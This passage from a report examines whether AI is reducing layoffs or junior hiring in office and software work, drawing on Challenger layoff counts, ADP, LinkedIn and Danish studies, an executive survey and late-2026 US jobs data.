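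On 11 March, two weeks after Block's announcement, Altman spoke at an infrastructure summit held by the investment company BlackRock. Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, shows that he complained about companies blaming AI for their layoffs in an answer about where the United States was vulnerable. He worried that Americans would adopt AI too slowly because they disliked it, and he mentioned layoffs alongside the complaint that data centres drive up electricity prices. OpenAI would benefit if the public blamed fewer layoffs on AI, so Altman has a stake in what he says about AI washing, as he does in what he says about productivity.

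Besides discussing AI washing, Altman acknowledged the risk to workers. Later in the same conversation, he said that capitalism had depended on some balance of power between labour and capital, and that this would change if many people in current jobs found it hard "to outwork a GPU", the type of chip that runs AI models. He said he was "not a long-term jobs doomer" but expected the next few years to be "a painful adjustment", and that nobody knew what to do about it. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he also described start-ups that deliberately kept their headcount low and spent the money on computing instead.

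His "delighted to be wrong" remark in May was therefore a change of mood, and it fits what he had said about AI washing. If many of the layoffs blamed on AI had other causes, AI had displaced fewer people than the headlines suggested.

### How many layoffs do companies blame on AI?

The most widely quoted count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month it totals the job cuts that US employers have announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. It does not check whether the reason is true or whether the employer carries out the cuts. The totals below come from Human Resources Director and from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and the shares are calculated from those totals.

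| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 4.7% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 20.6% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 2.9% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 27.9% |

The share of cuts attributed to AI more than quadrupled in a year, partly because other cuts fell. Government employers announced about 300,000 cuts by November in 2025 and fewer than 24,000 in 2026. Total cuts outside government also fell by roughly a quarter, even though the number attributed to AI rose by about 88,000. If AI had simply added new layoffs to the usual ones, that total should have risen. The totals are consistent with some employers now saying "AI" where they would once have said "restructuring", and also with AI displacing more people in a year when companies had fewer other reasons to cut.

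The monthly figures vary widely because a few large companies dominate them. AI accounted for a total of 8,688 announced cuts from August to October, then for more than twice as many in November alone. Cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 in November 2026. If most of those are part of Procter & Gamble's plan for 2030 and Challenger attributed them all to AI, one company accounts for well over half of November's AI total. Those jobs will be cut over four years, some of them through retirement.

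Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, as Fortune reported in December. Challenger's total through the end of October was 193,226, within 8% of Goldman's count. Their agreement shows that both recorded roughly what companies said, but it doesn't show that AI caused the layoffs.

Both numbers are tiny compared with all layoffs in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly employer survey has found roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals a month in recent years. That makes about 71 million over the 42 months of Goldman's count, and Goldman's 208,000 is 0.3% of them. Even in 2026, when companies blamed AI much more often, Challenger's figure is less than 1% of the layoffs expected in eleven months. The government's number includes people who were dismissed for poor work or whose seasonal jobs ended, and most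 of the people it counts had jobs that a coding agent can't do. AI's share of layoffs in software or insurance must be higher, but nobody has a comparable count of the reasons for layoffs in those industries.

Both counts will be too high if AI washing is common, if employers don't carry out the cuts they announce, or if they refill the same jobs under another title.

Counts of layoffs attributed to AI can just as easily be too low. Some companies play down the role of AI, as Estrada noted, perhaps because they fear angering employees and customers. A small firm that lets two bookkeepers go rarely announces it. Klarna's outside contractors could lose work to its AI assistant without Klarna laying anybody off. A company can also lose sales to a competitor that uses AI and then truthfully blame its layoffs on weak demand.

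Most importantly, the counts leave out people companies never hired. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Employment can stall without extra layoffs if companies replace fewer of the people who leave.

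## What the evidence shows about hiring in software and office work

Since late 2022, employers in the United States have hired fewer young people into jobs where AI can do much of the work. Experienced workers in the same jobs have mostly kept them, and total employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has continued to grow. Economists disagree about how much of the fall in hiring AI has caused. The fall began before Altman's remark, which some reporters took as a sign that companies would soon hire far fewer office workers.

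### How slower hiring shows up in the data

Widespread layoffs are easy to spot because more people leave their employers, claim unemployment benefits and report in government surveys which job they lost. Slower hiring is harder to see because it mainly affects people looking for their first job. They have no previous occupation, so the survey behind the American unemployment rate can't count them as unemployed programmers or accountants. If they go back to university or give up looking, they don't count as unemployed.

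Slower hiring can also shrink the youngest age group quickly while total employment hardly changes. For example, an occupation might have 1,000 workers, 80 of them aged 22 to 25. Each year 20 people join at 22, 20 turn 26 and 20 retire, and nobody else leaves. If employers start hiring only 16 beginners a year, the young group shrinks from 80 to 64 within four years, a fall of 20% without any layoffs. The occupation as a whole loses only 1.6% of its workers.

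Total employment and unemployment can therefore look healthy while beginners are struggling. To detect this, researchers need figures by age and occupation, and preferably separate counts of hires and departures.

### Young workers on American payrolls

The best-known figures of this kind come from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of their work current AI systems can do or speed up. Software development and customer service rank high, and construction ranks low.

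| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed group | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed groups | +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed groups | −11% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed groups | +10% |

For every 100 young people in exposed jobs in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. If these jobs had grown as fast as the less exposed ones, there would have been 110. The shortfall of 21 is 19% of 110, which is the study's headline figure. Measured the same way, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. About half of the June 2026 shortfall comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, and employment of young people in exposed jobs fell by 11%, not 19%.

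Employment in the most exposed group grew a little more slowly than average, and people in their late thirties and forties did as well in exposed jobs as young people did in other jobs. These figures don't support the idea of a general collapse in office work.

The shortfall came from slower hiring. Since 2022, both hiring and departures have slowed at all ages. Among young workers, departures slowed at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, which would be odd if employers were pushing them out. But hiring slowed more in the exposed occupations. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment claims in California that suggests higher layoff rates among graduates in exposed jobs.

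Differences between occupations make AI a more likely cause. The researchers also used data on conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand a task over to AI from those where they mostly work on it together. Employment of young people fell where handing over was common, by about 10% for each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations). In occupations where people mostly worked with the AI, employment of young people did not fall, and employment of workers over 40 rose slightly. There is no obvious reason why a general business slowdown would produce this pattern.

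Employers cut hiring but barely changed pay. Base pay hardly differed between jobs more and less exposed to AI, both for new employees and for those who stayed. The data leave out bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of pay in software.

The researchers call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole shortfall. There are three main reasons for caution, starting with education. Jobs exposed to AI tend to require a degree, and when the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 percentage points to 9 and was only weakly significant. If graduates had a hard time for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller number is the better estimate. But AI is particularly good at knowledge people learn from books and lectures, so comparing only similarly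 educated occupations may also remove part of AI's effect.

Exposed occupations had also done unusually well early in the pandemic. Young people's employment in them rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier rise, and came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The other 17 points took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level.

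ADP's customers are also larger than the average American employer. In the government's large American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13.2 in the ADP data, and the true increase could easily have been zero. The two sources agree much better for professional, information and financial services, at 21.3 and 23.1 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the government survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing better than others. Although the survey's margin of error is wide, the ADP figures therefore look reliable for the offices Altman was talking about, but not for the whole economy.

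### Unemployment and first jobs

In a study Anthropic published in March 2026, its economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory examined the same question using the government's monthly household survey. They counted a task as exposed only if AI could in theory halve the time it takes and people were using Claude for it at work. By this measure, AI covered 75% of the work of computer programmers, the highest share of any occupation. Across all computing and mathematical jobs, it covered 33% of the work, though it could in theory have sped up 94%.

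Massenkoff and McCrory compared the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with the 30% who had no exposure. Since ChatGPT came out, unemployment had risen slightly more among the exposed workers, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. They estimated that their method would detect a difference of about one percentage point, so they would have seen it if AI had doubled unemployment among exposed workers from 3% to 6%, just as the recession of 2007 to 2009 doubled the national rate.

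They then looked at how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. Each month about 2% of them started a job in an unexposed occupation, and this share stayed steady. The share starting a job in a highly exposed occupation fell by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, it was 14% lower than in 2022. There was no such fall among people over 25. According to TechInformed, Anthropic corrected its chart of job starts on 8 March because the labels for the two groups were swapped, so anyone who relied on the first version may have drawn the opposite conclusion.

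The 14% is only just statistically significant, and people often misreport job changes in surveys. Some of the young people not hired into exposed jobs may have stayed in their existing jobs, found other work or continued studying. But the study uses different data and a different measure of exposure from the ADP research, and it also finds fewer young people starting exposed jobs and no clear rise in unemployment.

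### Is it the companies using AI that hire fewer juniors?

If AI is reducing junior hiring, companies that use it should have cut junior hiring more than companies that don't. Two large studies tested this and reached opposite conclusions.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up fewer than 4% of the firms but employed about 16% of the workers.

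From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same path at firms that adopted AI as at other firms. It then dropped at the adopters, and after six quarters was about 9% lower than the comparison with other firms implied. Senior employment kept growing. Comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm also showed a difference of about 9%, which a fall in sales or a change in strategy would not produce if it affected everyone at the firm equally. The fall was concentrated in occupations exposed to AI, and adopters also began to leave tasks that AI can do out of their job advertisements for juniors.

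Again, the cause was slower hiring. Compared with other firms, each adopter hired about 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter and lost 1.1 fewer, a net difference of 2.9 juniors per quarter. The paper puts the fall in hiring at about 80%, measured against an average of 5.06 hires. That percentage is probably misleading, because the average seems to cover all firms and adopters are more than four times as large as the average firm. If they hired in proportion to their size, four fewer hires would be a fall of less than a fifth.

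Junior employment began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. This timing is surprising because few companies could have reorganised their work around it by then. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms expected AI to take over junior tasks and cut hiring early because that would cost less than layoffs later. This is almost exactly what Altman advised, and it follows the same reasoning as the hire-or-wait model. If they are right, some companies were already doing this three years before his warning. The researchers could not test this explanation directly. They also point out that the fall in junior hiring may turn out to be temporary if companies overestimated what AI would soon be able to do.

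Many companies use AI without advertising for a specialist, and the study counts them as non-adopters, which probably makes the measured effect too small. Adopters are also larger and more often in technology, so something other than AI may have affected their junior workers in particular in 2023.

The evidence from Denmark looks different. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants, marketing staff and office clerks. About 43% of workplaces encouraged staff to use chatbots.

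Total hours changed in much the same way at those workplaces as at the others, and the estimates rule out an effect of more than 2%. The share of young workers also changed similarly in both groups. Across Denmark, that share had fallen by about 0.6 percentage points from roughly 8%. Even on the least favourable reading of the data, workplaces that encouraged chatbots could account for only 0.14 points, less than a quarter of the fall.

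At the workplaces where employers encouraged chatbots, paid for them and offered training, 93% of workers had tried them at work and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, including new ones such as checking what the AI had written. This may be why employers did not need fewer people, at least by the end of 2024.

### Why the studies disagree

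| Study | Country | Latest data | Comparison | Result for young or junior workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | United States | June 2026 | More and less exposed jobs | 19% shortfall, through slower hiring |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | United States | March 2025 | Firms that did and did not advertise for AI specialists | About 9% lower, mainly through slower hiring |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark | December 2024 | Workplaces that did and did not encourage chatbots | No measurable difference |

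The studies reach different results partly because they count different things as adopting AI. An American firm that pays a specialist to build AI into its operations has probably gone further than a Danish office that tells staff they may use a chatbot. Even at the Danish comparison workplaces, which did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one for work. If chatbots affected hiring there too, comparing them with workplaces that promoted chatbots would understate the effect. But this can't fully explain the conflicting results, since Humlum and Vestergaard found no difference even at the workplaces that had invested most heavily.

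Employers' expectations about AI may matter more. If every employer in a country hired fewer juniors because managers had read that AI would soon do junior work, young workers would lose out everywhere, but companies that already use AI would look no different from those that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard mention hiring freezes in anticipation of AI as one possible reason for the Danish decline. Their results are therefore strong evidence that chatbots had not replaced young workers in Denmark by 2024, but they reveal little about whether employers were hiring fewer of them because they expected AI to do so later.

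Timing only partly explains why the American and Danish results differ, because American firms that adopted AI had already cut junior employment by about 9% by mid-2024, before the Danish data end. But the Danish results date from when most people used AI by typing questions into a chatbot, so they can't be applied to coding agents that work alone for hours. In the ADP data, the shortfall has grown since then.

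Sweden's dismissal rules generally protect those who joined first, which makes it hard for a company to replace established staff. ProMarket reported that Swedish employers with high AI exposure do not appear to be laying off juniors in large numbers. They replace fewer of those who leave and hire new ones more slowly. American employers have done much the same, though they can dismiss people much more easily, so employment law is not the only reason companies prefer to adjust through hiring.

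### What executives report

Executives should know whether AI has changed their own staffing. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, reports a survey of nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Most were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers, and central banks helped recruit them in three of the four countries, which makes the answers more reliable than those from an ordinary online poll.

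Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI, but more than 90% of the executives said it had not affected employment there over the previous three years. In the first version, which Yotzov and colleagues published in February, over 80% reported no impact on employment or productivity. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average, raise output by 0.8% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years. That cut in employment would be about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

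A fall of 0.7% in three years would require few layoffs, if any. A company with 1,000 employees would need seven fewer. If 10% of its staff leave each year, about 300 people would leave in that time, and the company would only have to leave seven of them unreplaced. The forecast is also far milder than that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

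Nine in ten executives can see no effect even while young people are having trouble getting hired. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the workers in the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in exposed jobs. A 19% shortfall among those in exposed jobs comes to about 1% of all staff. An executive could overlook that or attribute it to a tight budget. The survey also left out companies that did not exist yet, which may create jobs with AI or take business from the surveyed firms.

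The average can also hide large differences between companies. Executives at large firms expected bigger cuts, and a few companies like Block may cut their staff sharply while most make no cuts. But executives planning a general retreat from hiring just before Altman spoke would probably have forecast a fall larger than 0.7%.

### Other reasons for weak hiring

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and make it less attractive to invest in projects that pay off years later, including new software and training beginners. The timing fits the fall in hiring, and some economists think higher rates explain much of it.

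Two checks count against the interest-rate explanation. Occupations that usually suffer when rates rise, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap for young workers stayed at about 18 points. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that the firms that later adopted AI had not cut junior jobs more than other firms after earlier rate rises. Neither check is perfect. The sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make physical goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rises affected software companies that depended on cheap borrowing. But the shortfall kept growing long after rates peaked.

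Overhiring in 2021 and 2022, when customers were spending more time and money online, is a good explanation for some of the fall in technology jobs. A company with too many people can stop hiring beginners for a year or two even if AI plays no part in the decision. But overhiring alone would not explain why the shortfall looks much the same when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms, or all computer occupations. A shortfall caused by overhiring also should have ended once staffing was back to normal.

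A change in American tax law hit software in particular. Until 2022, companies could deduct the full cost of developing software in the year they paid for it. After that, they had to spread the deduction for work done in the United States over five years, with only a tenth in the first year. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers would have no profit, but it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year and would owe $189,000 in tax on the other $900,000, at a rate of 21%. This gave companies a strong reason to hire fewer developers. Congress restored the full deduction for domestic work in July 2025. The shortfall among young workers still grew over the next eleven months, although companies may take longer than that to respond.

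The results that exclude technology firms and computer jobs show that the tax rule and the technology boom can't explain what happened in customer service or accounting, but they don't show what happened in software. The end of the boom, the tax rule and AI may all have hurt young developers at the same time, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects.

Offshoring is harder to assess. A company that has learned to work with staff at home may decide to hire in Poland or India instead, where staff cost less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not measure this directly, but they found slower employment growth for young people in AI-exposed jobs even where the work can't be done remotely, such as at a bank counter or a reception desk. So offshoring can't explain the whole slowdown. But it may well have contributed in software, which is among the easiest work to move abroad.

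Remote work may also hurt beginners at home, because they learn less when they rarely sit next to experienced colleagues. Lambert and Schindler found that AI exposure explains much less of the fall in junior hiring when they account for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as possible with payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall. The two teams used different data and defined juniors differently, and their disagreement is unresolved.

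A general slowdown in hiring hurts people who don't have a job yet the most. Occupations exposed to AI depend more on new graduates, who enter at 22 or later, so they could lose more young workers than other occupations even if every employer cut hiring by the same percentage. This probably contributes to the shortfall in young workers. But the shortfall also appears in jobs that need no degree and among people aged 18 to 21, where dependence on new graduates should matter less.

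AI, or the expectation of it, seems to be the best single explanation for the part of the shortfall that has appeared since 2023. It accounts for why the shortfall varies by age, why it differs between automated and assisted work, and why it kept growing after interest rates peaked. This judgement can't be used to estimate how many jobs young people have lost because of AI.

### The job market in late 2026

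The November jobs report, released on 4 December, showed that weak hiring can coincide with low unemployment. The economy lost 6,000 jobs while unemployment fell to 4%, and the government revised its job figures for September and October down by a total of 78,000, according to Inquisitr's *US economy loses 6,000 jobs in November as unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). J News Network reported in *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026) that employers had added an average of 67,000 jobs a month over the previous year.

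Unemployment fell from 4.1% to 4% because people stopped looking for work. The labour force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one, shrank by 178,000. A 4% rate with 6.9 million people unemployed implies a labour force of about 172 million. If all 178,000 had been unemployed, their departure alone would have lowered the rate by a tenth of a percentage point, the entire fall. Heather Long, the chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, said unemployment had fallen "for not great reasons". Lindsay Rosner of Goldman Sachs Asset Management still considered the job market solid.

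This report doesn't prove that AI had stopped companies from hiring. A change of 6,000 jobs is tiny among roughly 160 million employees, and the survey's margin of error is more than 100,000. Hiring was also flat in every major industry, including those where AI can do little of the work. If AI had been the main cause, hiring should have been clearly weaker in offices than on building sites and in hotels. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) named high interest rates and inflation as the pressures on employers.

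The report suggests that Altman's advice is riskier for young people now than it would have been in a boom. When companies in every industry are hiring cautiously, a graduate who can't find work as a developer has fewer alternatives.

### Has demand for engineers held up?

In January Altman saw no sign that demand for software was slowing, and he expected demand for engineers to grow, if "engineers" includes everyone who gets computers to make software. The ADP data run to June 2026, so they cover only the first five months after he spoke.

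The evidence doesn't support Altman's optimism about beginners in conventional jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that employment of young people has declined substantially in occupations including software development. Among young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell most in the West, which includes Silicon Valley. It fell there by about 21% from its November 2022 level, compared with about 7% in the South. The decline was also steeper in states where people use Claude most.

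After ChatGPT came out, base pay rose somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers, though the difference has since narrowed. This suggests that employers still had some use for young engineers. But companies may also have stopped hiring the lower-paid ones, which would raise the average even if nobody got a raise.

Experienced engineers probably fit Altman's forecast better. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 has grown in jobs exposed to AI, of which software development is a typical example. A company may need fewer people to write simple code and more who can decide what to build and check what an agent has produced. However, the ADP study combines developers with accountants and many others in each age group, so it can't show how much demand for senior engineers has grown.

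Job advertisements are a poor substitute for payroll data in measuring AI's effect on hiring. At the firms Hosseini and Lichtinger classed as AI adopters, advertisements for all kinds of jobs fell from early 2023 relative to those at other firms. But AI makes advertisements easier to write, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that it leads employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them. A recovery in advertisements for developers would therefore be weak evidence that companies were hiring them again.

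Neither kind of data can test the broader version of Altman's forecast, because people who make software in other jobs or on their own aren't counted as engineers. The number of people making software could have risen sharply in 2026 while the number of young people employed as software developers kept falling.
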